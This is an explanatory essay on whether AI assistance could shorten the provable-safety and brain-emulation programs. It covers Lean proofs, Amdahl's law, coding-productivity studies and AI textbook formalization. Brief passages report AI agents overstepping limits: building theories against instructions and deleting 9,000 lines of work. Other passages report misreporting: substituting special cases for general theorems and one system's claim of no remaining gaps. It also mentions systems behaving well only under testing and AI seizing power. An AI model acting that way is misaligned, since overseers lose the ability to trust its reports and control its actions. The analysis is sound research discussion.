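# Could AI assistance shorten the timelines of provable-safety and brain-emulation programs?

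## The two programs and why they are expected to be slow

Provable safety and whole brain emulation are two programs that some researchers have proposed as routes to advanced AI that people can trust. The provable-safety program aims to deploy an AI system only with a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the system's effects will stay within stated limits. Its supporters also call this goal "guaranteed safe AI". Whole brain emulation aims to build a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behavior. The two programs have almost nothing in common technically, since provable safety belongs to logic and software engineering and emulation to neuroscience and microscopy. But many people who worry about advanced AI have expected both to finish after other kinds of AI had already become dangerous. That expectation needs to be reconsidered because AI tools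 now write proofs and trace neurons.

### Proving that an AI system is safe

Developers mostly judge an AI system by testing it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which evaluators examined for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. A proof covers every case that falls under its statement, including cases that no tester thought of.

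Their framework, which also underlies the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee, which outsiders can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxin. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier has to establish that the risk of harmful use for a given sequence stays below a stated bound. Without the world model, a proof could show that the machine refuses every sequence on a certain list, but it couldn't cover the harm a molecule might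 do after it leaves the machine.

Besides a proof of perfect safety, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper bound on the probability of a violation and, where no such bound can be obtained, an estimate that becomes exact as computing time grows. Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps, then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and about 37% after 10,000. Long deployments therefore need a very accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal.

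The program is meant to provide safety without anyone having to understand or trust the AI itself. A neural network can stay opaque as long as the verifier and the world model together show that its outputs meet the specification. Rival companies or states could also check each other's certificates even if they have little trust in each other, much as parties to nuclear treaties have relied on verification.

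All three parts are hard to build. Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know well, but human users and the world economy are much harder to model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda, includes world models with formal guarantees but acknowledges that they remain challenging to construct. Specifications are hard to write because words like "harm" are vague. A measurable proxy for harm may match actual harm in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimizes against the proxy. Proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes what Dalrymple and colleagues call "highly specialised cognitive labour", and the best-known verified programs, the operating-system core seL4 and the compiler CompCert, took specialists years.

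Some critics think the world is too complex for an adequate model to exist. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the verifier can take the model's uncertainty into account and still provide a guarantee, though a weaker one. They add that the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that such plans could only work in a world predictable enough to model. This second reply suggests only that an accurate model could exist somewhere, perhaps inside the AI, while the stronger versions of the program need a model that human experts can read and audit.

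### How a proof assistant works

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked logic, that a system meets its specification for every input the specification covers. The usual tool is a proof assistant, a program in which a user writes statements and proofs in a formal language. *Theorem Proving in Lean*, an introduction to the proof assistant used for most recent machine-written proofs, explains that every step must be justified by earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately by axioms.

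Lean's creator, de Moura, in his slides *Lean* (2026), demonstrates this with a proof that 3 is odd. With a name added to the theorem, it takes two lines:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if there is some k for which n = 2k + 1. In the second line, the statement `odd 3` comes after the colon and the proof comes after `:=`. The proof gives 1 as the value of k, and `by decide` tells Lean to work out whether 3 equals 2 × 1 + 1. Lean turns this into a complete proof and passes it to the kernel, the small trusted part of the program that checks every step. Here the check succeeds. If the user wrote 2 instead of 1, the proof would need 3 to equal 5, and Lean would reject it.

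A proof checker applies the same test whether a mathematician worked out the proof with care or a language model found it after a thousand failed attempts. Wrong attempts use computing time, but the checker rejects them. Proof-writing therefore suits unreliable AI unusually well, because a short program that people can inspect can check even a proof that was very hard to find.

Users can also leave gaps in a proof. In the line `theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := sorry`, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for the proof. Lean accepts it with a warning so that people can sketch a long argument and fill in the pieces later. It treats the missing proof as an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor can therefore show the check marks for a finished proof beside a theorem that depends on another theorem ending in `sorry`.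 The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including `sorryAx` if there is a gap in its own proof or in any theorem it uses.

The kernel could contain a bug. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, reduced that worry by writing a second, independent checker, which can recheck all of Lean's mathematical library and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. He also proved parts of the kernel correct. Even with a correct kernel, a proof file can mislead, for instance by changing how Lean interprets the theorem. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool that builds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.

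None of this helps if the trusted statement is wrong. If the definition above mistakenly read n = k + 1, Lean would accept a proof that 4 is odd, with 3 as the witness, even though the kernel was working correctly. That mistake is easy to spot in a one-line definition, but a formal definition of harm to a human being could run to many pages. De Moura expects that people will still have to read the specification and confirm that it matches what they meant.

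### From a preserved brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the standard roadmap for the other program. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was not there.

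The work begins with a dead brain. Technicians use chemicals to preserve the tissue's structure, then cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter). An electron microscope takes a picture of each slice. The pictures, in order, form an image stack, each showing a cross-section slightly deeper than the last. The experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 nanometers within a slice and 50 nanometers between slices. At that resolution, one cubic millimeter of brain yields 20,000 pictures of 40 billion pixels each.

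In a single picture, the long, thin branch of a neuron appears as one small outline among many. Tracing the neuron means matching that outline from one picture to the next until the outlines form the three-dimensional shape of the whole cell. Software makes the first attempt, called segmentation, and people then correct its errors, which is called proofreading. The typical errors are splits, where the software breaks one neuron into pieces, and merges, where it joins two neurons into one. The thinnest branches are about 50 nanometers across, so a branch that runs flat along a slice may appear in only one or two pictures, and a single damaged slice can hide it. Mistakes at such points matter because a false merge attributes all of one cell's connections to another.

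The pictures also show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them is called a connectome. This wiring diagram leaves out much that affects how the neurons behave, because electron microscopy reveals little about which chemical messengers a synapse uses, which receptors receive them, or which ion channels set how readily a cell fires. The next stage is therefore to identify the types of cells and synapses and estimate their properties, partly from recordings of living animals. Modelers then turn the result into equations and run them on a computer, with the model connected to a simulated body and surroundings. Finally, they compare the model's activity and behavior with the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom want validation at every earlier step too, so that bad data does not carry over into later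 ones.

Under their roadmap, a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbors should be enough to emulate it, even if no one understands how it thinks. This assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that there is some level of detail, coarser than individual atoms, below which finer processes make no difference to what the brain as a whole does. If no such level exists, they write, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants placed this level somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still counted the question of which biological details matter among the field's main unsolved problems.

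Emulation appeals to people as a route to safe AI because it starts from a familiar kind of mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes emulations as a relatively known quantity that would have human values. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Emulations could also provide more time for safety research. If a developer had a four-year lead over its rivals and ran emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, the researchers would experience four thousand years in which to work out safety measures. Salamon does not regard emulation as a stable end point, since emulated researchers could build other kinds of AI, and a clan of copies of one person might seize power.

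The case for emulation also depends on finishing it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a true human emulation would be a great help, but that a partly successful project would mainly give useful ideas to ordinary AI developers. Salamon concedes much of this, including that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. If the objection is right, a slow emulation program may do harm rather than simply fail, because it would add to the danger during the years it remains unfinished.

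Brain emulation has progressed slowly. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published its first connectome in 1986. Almost forty years later, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm reproduced specific behaviors. Complete connectomes existed for the worm and the fruit fly, but the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain. Images of an entire mouse brain at 10-nanometer resolution would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Recording of neural activity lagged further behind, and no team had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation.

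### What AI tools might change

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emulation, notes that past discussions generally assumed emulation was a long way off. Some people now expect AGI sooner, and have asked whether emulation could be sped up enough to come first. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* is a forum post about a variant that grows a simulated brain from an embryo. Its author expects superintelligence to arrive before humans could develop this without AI help, unless there is a long pause in AI development. Supporters of provable safety have the same timing problem. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend less demanding safety methods alongside their own, because nobody knows when AI will reach each level of danger.

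Both programs are slow in large part because they need skilled labor, which AI might supply. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI that interacts only with a proof assistant and learns mathematics and computer science but little about the wider world. They think this system could do much of the proof work at close to expert level without having dangerous abilities. Other AI systems could suggest specifications and look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. In brain emulation, software already does the first round of tracing.

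AI tools could fail to shorten the timelines if they speed up the wrong stages. Proofs might become very easy to produce while researchers still argued over how to define harm, or lacked a world model good enough to prove anything useful about. Software might trace neurons perfectly while the microscopes still needed years to produce the images, and nobody could yet work out how a neuron behaves from its shape and connections.

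AI assistance could also fail because only AI that is already dangerous can provide it. This risk is greatest for the hardest stages. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that an accurate and interpretable model of human behavior would itself amount to an AGI. The tool that could complete the world model might then be what the guarantee was meant to contain. They propose describing people by a set of possible behaviors and requiring a proof that holds for all of them. This requires less knowledge of people, but the AI system has to be safe even against behavior that no real person would show. For emulation, Salamon raises the possibility that a partially controlled AGI could build the first emulations, which would then help to design a safer successor. Developers would have to keep that AGI under control before they had the safety it was supposed to provide. Its work would also be harder to check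 than a proof, because neuroscientists have no counterpart to Lean's kernel and, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, no agreed standard for judging whether an emulation is faithful.

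## How speeding up one stage changes a program's finishing date

Suppose a research program needs 20 years of work, with each stage starting when the previous one ends. Proof work takes 60% of the time, or 12 years. The other 8 years go to tasks such as agreeing on a specification and building a world model. If AI tools make the proof work 100 times faster, it takes about six weeks. The whole program still takes 8.1 years, and even instant proofs couldn't bring it below 8, because the other tasks are as slow as before.

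### Amdahl's law

The general rule behind this example is Amdahl's law. If a share p of a serial program (one whose stages run one after another) becomes s times faster, the speedup factor for the whole program is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the share of the time that stays the same, and p/s is the accelerated share after the speedup. The factor can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. In the 20-year example, that limit is 2.5.

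| Speedup of proof work | Length of program | Speedup of program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 1 |
| 2 times | 14 years | 1.43 |
| 10 times | 9.2 years | 2.17 |
| 100 times | 8.12 years | 2.46 |
| Unlimited | 8 years | 2.5 |

The first tenfold speedup saves almost 11 years, and a second tenfold speedup saves about 13 months. After that, cutting the other 8 years by a tenth would save more time than any further improvement in the proof tools.

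Amdahl (1967) made the argument about computers. He doubted that machines with many processors would be much faster than machines with one, because about 40% of the instructions in typical runs were data "housekeeping" that seemed to have to run in sequence. He estimated that even if designers cut the housekeeping by half or slightly more, the remainder would limit the speedup to five to seven times.

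Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with faster machines take on bigger problems. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on 1,024 processors. The serial part took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, so Amdahl's formula limited the speedup to roughly 110 to 200. The group reported more than 1,000 because it had enlarged the simulations and the serial part had not grown with them. Amdahl's formula measures how much sooner a team can finish a given job, while Gustafson was calculating how much more work it can do in the same time. A provable-safety team with very fast proof tools might therefore prove things about a much larger world model and still finish no earlier.

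### When the tools keep improving

Amdahl's formula uses a single value of s, but AI tools may improve while the program is running. A simple way to include this is to let the speedup double at regular intervals:

s(t) = 2^(t/d)

Here t is the number of years from now and d is the doubling time in years. The tools give no speedup at the start, a twofold speedup after one doubling time and a fourfold speedup after two. Adding up the work done at these rising speeds until time T gives (d/ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.693. Setting this equal to W, the years the work would take at human speed, gives the finishing time:

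T = d · log2(1 + W · ln 2 / d)

With 20 years of work and a doubling time of one year, T is 3.9 years. The team gets through 1.4 years' worth of work in the first year, 2.9 in the second and 5.8 in the third. It finishes the remaining half in less than 11 months.

The finishing date depends more on the doubling time than on the amount of work. Doubling the work from 20 years to 40 moves the finish from 3.9 to 4.8 years, while lengthening the doubling time from one year to two moves it from 3.9 to 6.0 years. The one-year doubling time is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that the tools speed up every part of the work and that the doubling never slows.

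The first of those assumptions fails when a program has a fixed-duration stage, one whose length AI assistance hardly changes, such as running microscopes or changing a law. Suppose the 8 years of other work in the original example are of this kind. If the proof work comes first, it takes 3.2 years with the improving tools, and the program finishes after 11.2 years. If the fixed stage comes first, the tools are 256 times faster than people by the time it ends, so the proof work takes about 17 days and the program finishes after 8.05 years. The fixed stage takes up most of the schedule in both cases.

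A short fixed stage delays a program much less at the beginning than at the end. A one-year wait before the 20-year job delays the finish by only about five weeks, because the tools improve during the wait and the team would have done little in that year anyway, while the same wait at the end delays it by a full year. Brain emulation has a long fixed stage near the beginning, because microscopes must finish imaging a brain, such as a mouse's, before software can finish tracing it.

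### Parallel stages and rework

Few large programs are strictly serial. If one team did the 12 years of proof work while another did the 8 years of other work, the program would take 12 years rather than 20. Making the proofs 1.5 times faster would cut that to 8 years, but speeding them up further would make no difference because the other work would still take 8 years. The longest chain of stages that have to wait for one another, which project planners call the critical path, determines the finishing date. Overlapping the stages shortens the program but also reduces the time AI can save.

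Researchers also return to earlier stages. A failed proof may reveal a mistake in the specification, and an emulation that behaves wrongly may send its builders back to the cell measurements. Suppose the 20 years consist of four rounds, each with 2 years of revising the specification and world model and 3 years of proving. If proofs become 100 times faster, the four rounds take 8.1 years, the same as if each stage happened only once. But faster proofs may also change the number of rounds. If they expose bad specifications early enough to save a round, the program takes 6.1 years, less than the supposed minimum of 8. If the team works hastily and needs a fifth round, it takes about 10.2. Adding or removing a round changes the finishing date by about two years, compared with about six weeks for going from 100-fold faster proofs to instant ones.

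### Evidence from software teams

Programmers were among the first to adopt AI tools widely, and their work leaves records at every stage. The cleanest evidence concerns an early stage and an older tool, an assistant that suggests code as a person types. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomized trials of this tool, covering 4,867 developers, and found that developers with access to it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Two studies from 2026 cover newer tools and later stages, but neither assigned the tools at random.

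*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

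That ratio also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with the output of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46. This assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues, although developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

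The extra code then had to get through review. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline but its reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept up its pace largely by doing without human review. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but this measure would miss defects that take longer to appear.

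A provable-safety program could make a similar trade. People still have to check the specification, and a team under pressure to finish could shorten its schedule by reading it less carefully. Someone who looked only at the finishing date could not tell whether the team had done this.

He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The company they studied was keen on AI, put no limit on tool spending and had many new projects. In repositories started before 2022, the gain from adoption was about 12% and statistically uncertain, compared with 44% in newer ones. The study also tracks work only as far as pull requests, and more work remains before a product is finished.

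Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, partly to keep undetected AI users out of the comparison group. They compared the two developers' output up to 30 weeks after adoption. The study covers autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and autonomous agents that work alone. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect, from the smallest unit of output to the largest. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

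| Output | Multiple of level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The two figures cover slightly different tools. The 30% is the sum of a 10% effect from autocomplete and a 20% effect from agents that work alongside developers. It leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases. Both figures also add together effects on different groups of people, those who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and those who adopted agents in 2025.

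Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that their commits were still 23% higher at the end of the period. This timing could explain some of the AI effect, but 23% is far too small to explain most of it. The study covers only public code, and its release figures come from the minority of developers who had published releases before adopting the tools.

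Releasing more apps did not increase their total use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users never found them.

To explain the shrinking gains, they use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. The model's key parameter, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra reviewing. They estimate a value of 0.25 from the autocomplete data. At 0.5, their formula would have the same form as Amdahl's law, and with the weight they give to the earlier stage, unlimited code would raise the next stage's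 output at most fourfold. At 0.25, the limit is about 1.6 times. They call the model highly stylized, and it assumes that people don't move from writing code to reviewing it. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends such moves and suggests that companies shift resources to the late stages of development.

Both studies count output per week or month, which is closer to Gustafson's question than to Amdahl's. A 30% rise in releases doesn't mean any particular release came out sooner, because developers may have worked on more projects at once. The studies are good evidence that gains are smaller for finished products than for individual tasks, but they can't provide a value of p for a program to prove an AI system safe or emulate a brain.

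The two studies also bear on whether speedups keep growing, as the doubling formula assumes. In both, the effect of AI agents grew over the months after adoption, but the researchers explain this differently. He and colleagues link the growth to developers' accumulated use of the tools, though they could not separate out the effect of better models. Demirer and colleagues mainly credit better models, because early users of one agent, Claude Code, became much more productive after a new model came out in November 2025, while autocomplete users in 2022, whose model did not change, showed no such rise. A team that reaches its proof stage ten years from now will get the full speedup at once if the growth comes from better models, but will have to build it up over time if the growth comes from practice.

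### Reading a headline speedup

Developers of AI tools often advertise much larger factors than these. The "350x" in Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, for instance, compares about 15 hours of human work on a set of machine-checked proofs with an estimated 2.75 person-years without AI. A person-year measures effort, not calendar time, and ten people might do ten person-years of work in one year. The ratio also leaves out the time the AI spent running, which a program would still have to wait for.

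Even if the proof work in the 20-year example took 350 times less calendar time, the program would still need 8.03 years, a speedup of 2.5 times. If proofs made up only 20% of the program, the same tool would speed it up by 1.25 times. The tool would probably not work for every proof. If a tenth of the proof work still took as long as before, the 12 years of proving would shrink to about 1.2 years, nearly all of it spent on the proofs the tool could not do, and that stage would speed up by a factor of just under 10.

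## Machine-written proofs of mathematics

The last section's example used an invented figure of 12 years for the proof work. Real figures for how fast AI can write proofs come mainly from mathematics, where several teams have used AI for autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs. The translation is hard because mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can fill in, while Lean's kernel checks every step. Most of these teams build on Mathlib, Lean's community library of definitions and theorems. It held about 2.2 million lines of code in early 2026, most of them written by people.

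### How one system translated a textbook

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoProver, a system whose code is public. The researchers gave it a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to count things. A language model chose 340 of the book's theorems and definitions as targets. RepoProver then worked through the book with about 30,000 agents, each a separate session of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that could edit files and run Lean.

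For each chapter, a sketcher agent writes the definitions and theorem statements in Lean and puts the placeholder `sorry` where each proof should go. A prover agent then takes one theorem and tries to replace its `sorry` with a proof. If the statement is wrong or the proof needs a missing lemma, the prover can fix the problem itself or report it.

Hundreds of agents can't edit the same files at once, so RepoProver uses version control, as software companies do. Each agent works on its own copy of the project and submits its changes as a pull request. Two reviewer agents read the request. One compares the Lean statements with the textbook, and the other judges the quality of the code, including whether it duplicates existing work. Either can approve the request, ask for changes or reject it, and an agent gets up to ten rounds of revision. An approved request goes into a merge queue, which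 adds requests to the main version one at a time, and only if the whole project still compiles.

When a problem is larger than one proof, agents record it in an issue tracker, which is a folder of short text files. Each file describes a job, such as replacing a stand-in definition with the real one and repairing the proofs that relied on it. Maintainer agents do these jobs and may change a dozen files at once. Other agents close issues that are already solved, or check progress toward the 340 targets.

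After a week, RepoProver had proved every target, in about 130,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, but it can't check whether a Lean statement means the same as the sentence in the book. Gloeckle and colleagues relied on the reviewer agents and their own spot checks for that, and they acknowledge that some statements may not match the book.

### Where the work got stuck

Only about 12% of the agents got their changes into the main version. Agents that never resumed after the researchers restarted the system used just over half of the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

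The merge queue was one bottleneck. Requests waited so long that the main version changed before they could be merged, and the agents had to revise their work and queue again. Some gave up and opened new issues, which launched more agents and made the queue longer. Much as at the software company in the last section, the agents produced code faster than the project could merge it.

Definitions caused subtler problems. Agents working on different chapters wrote three equivalent definitions of the same kind of partition. The two Lean definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution were not equivalent, and both were wrong. The involution is a rule for rearranging a table of numbers, and the textbook takes five pages to define it. Prover agents proved lemmas that happened to hold for a wrong definition and moved on. When a lemma was false, they reported counterexamples but did not trace the fault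 back to the definition.

Agents also began to build a whole theory, against their instructions, to prove a formula for counting domino tilings that the textbook mentions without proof. Gloeckle and colleagues stopped the run a few times, changed the prompts and started separate agents to work out what was blocking each remaining target. They wrote no proofs and describe their own input as negligible, but it included noticing that the project had gone wrong.

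### Simpler systems

A single agent can produce this much code. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, used one on Munkres's textbook on topology, the study of properties such as continuity and connectedness. He gave ChatGPT 5.2 a file of working rules and a little-known proof checker called Megalodon. Whenever nothing in the session had changed for a minute, a script sent the agent the same short prompt to read the rules and keep working. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks.

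Some rules came from accidents. One forbids throwing away finished work, because the agent had once deleted 9,000 lines. The agent also sometimes wrote down a special case instead of the general theorem, which Urban considered dangerous because it might later treat the special case as the full theorem. He could direct the agent to a particular result. After he told it to finish the Tietze extension theorem before doing anything else, the proof took about 20 hours and 10,000 lines.

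Urban's version was still incomplete in January 2026. By April, he and three colleagues had covered all 39 sections in another proof assistant with no gaps, as they report in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026). About 83% of the interaction with the agent was automatic. People stepped in mainly to correct the agent's habits, such as choosing only easy goals.

The system in *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) converted 479 pages, mostly from textbooks on real and convex analysis, into Lean in about three weeks. It writes all the statements first, then freezes them while it fills in the proofs. It keeps an edit only if Lean then reports fewer errors or fewer gaps. On sample sections, the system filled 45% to 64% of the gaps with one try at each proof, and all of them when it could keep revising using this feedback. *M2F* reports that no gaps remained in the whole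 project, but *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) later counted 12 gaps and 4 unnecessary axioms in the released files.

| Project | Pages | Lines of code | Lines per page | Time | Pages per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology in Isabelle | 241 | 85,472 | 355 | 24 active days | 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | 479 | 153,853 | 321 | about 3 weeks | 23 |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | about 500 | about 130,000 | 260 | 1 week | 71 |

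The last column reflects the amount of computing each team ran in parallel at least as much as the skill of the models. The books also differ in difficulty, and Gloeckle and colleagues point out that Mathlib already covered much of the analysis that M2F formalized.

### The price of a page

RepoProver's agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million, which would cost $430,000 at list prices, or about $860 a page. The actual cost was probably much lower, because Anthropic charges only a tenth of the normal price for text that a model has already processed in the same session. The logs did not record how often this discount applied, so Gloeckle and colleagues assumed that every agent had a session of average length, about 55 turns. On that assumption, the cost of reading falls by 79% and the total is about $100,000, or roughly $200 a page and $300 a target. They think better management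 of the agents could cut this by a factor of 3 to 10 without better models, to between $20 and $67 a page.

Urban reports a cost of about $100 for his two weeks, but this was his share of a flat-rate subscription, which can be far cheaper than paying for each token. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, give both prices for their system, Theo. They tested it on 32 problems drawn at random from PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems already stated in Lean. Theo proved all 32, which suggests a success rate of at least about 91% on the full set. The work used about $150 of a subscription, or $5 a problem, and would have cost $939 at metered prices, or $29 a problem.

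Theo also formalized the main theorems of seven research papers. This cost about $1,200 in subscriptions and would have cost $13,681 at metered prices, or nearly $2,000 a paper. Metered prices were 6 times the subscription price for the competition problems and 11 times for the papers. If Urban's subscription carried a similar discount, his two weeks would have cost $600 to $1,100 at metered prices. That is still far less than RepoProver cost, but he had not finished the book, and a large research program could not count on flat-rate plans to cover its computing.

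The price for research papers also depends on how much a system may assume without proof. For five of the seven papers, Theo assumed at least one result as an axiom. Four of those papers relied on theorems from earlier work. In the fifth, Theo found that a lemma was false as stated and produced a counterexample that a computer could check. The published proof therefore does not work as written, though the theorem may still be true. Referees at a leading conference in theoretical computer science had accepted that paper.

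### What people would have needed

Calculating speedup factors from these figures also requires knowing how long people would have taken, and none of the teams timed people on the same text. Gloeckle and colleagues say that $100,000 is no more than the salaries of a human team, but they don't show how they estimated those salaries. By a rough calculation, the claim holds if an expert costs $100,000 a year and formalizes no more than two pages per working day. That pace seems plausible for graduate mathematics, but it is a guess.

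The speedup in calendar time is even less certain. If one expert needed a year for the book, RepoProver was 52 times faster. Five experts who divided the same work perfectly would finish in about ten weeks, which would reduce the speedup to about 10. Neither figure includes the time that Gloeckle and colleagues spent building the system.

Wang and colleagues write that experts would typically need "months or years" for what M2F did in three weeks, but they give no measurement to support this. Theorem Labs calculated its 350-fold saving for *lf-lean* by counting the human hours spent with AI and estimating the effort without it. The price comparison for Theo is with other AI systems. The machine times in this section are fairly reliable, but every time given for humans working without AI is an estimate, usually by the people who built the AI system.

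### When the library lacks the subject

Gloeckle and colleagues chose a textbook that proves nearly everything it uses and whose theorems were mostly not in Mathlib, so the agents could not copy them. Mathlib did contain the background that the book builds on.

Meek and colleagues picked a harder case, a textbook on numerical methods for ordinary differential equations. These equations describe how something changes over time, such as a satellite's position, and numerical methods approximate their solutions step by step. Mathlib contained almost nothing on the subject, so the agents had to build the theory themselves. They fully proved 84 of the book's 175 statements, or 48%. For another 12, they wrote the statement in Lean but did not finish the proof.

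Progress varied widely between chapters. In four of the five, the agents at least stated more than 74% of the results in Lean. In the longest, on Runge–Kutta methods, a widely used family of techniques, they did so for only 35%.

The missing library probably explains much of the shortfall, but the experiment can't show how much. Meek and colleagues used their own system, which ran a single loop of planning, writing and evaluating, and they did not try it on a subject that Mathlib covers well. With a larger budget, the system might have finished more of the book. Their audit also found that many of the finished statements did not match the textbook, a problem that belongs to the question of how people decide what to prove.

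Research papers can be hard to formalize even where the library is adequate. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeanMarathon* that a textbook gives an AI system a detailed plan to follow, while a research paper may skip steps or contain errors. An agent may then end up proving something true but irrelevant. Their system has a separate agent compare the target theorems with the paper before large-scale proving begins. It formalized all seven target theorems from two recent papers, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total. A commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours.

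### Proofs of more than ten million lines

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, an internal model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days with occasional high-level guidance from people. That is about 100,000 lines for each of the 129 pages in Wiles's paper, nearly 400 times RepoProver's ratio. Wiles could cite decades of earlier work in number theory, but a formal proof requires all of that work to be proved in Lean too. A price per page is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the background is already in the library.

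The 11-day figure also excludes some of the effort. Anthropic had made several earlier attempts, which supplied about 7% of the substantive lines. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) reports that the first run with many agents stalled because the agents lost track of the project's state. The later run used a shared graph showing which theorems depended on which, a feature that Gloeckle and colleagues had wanted for RepoProver. Anthropic also drew on files from a project at Imperial College London, where mathematicians had already published an 86-page plan for the formalization. People had expected the job to take years, but this was only a forecast, as no human team had finished it.

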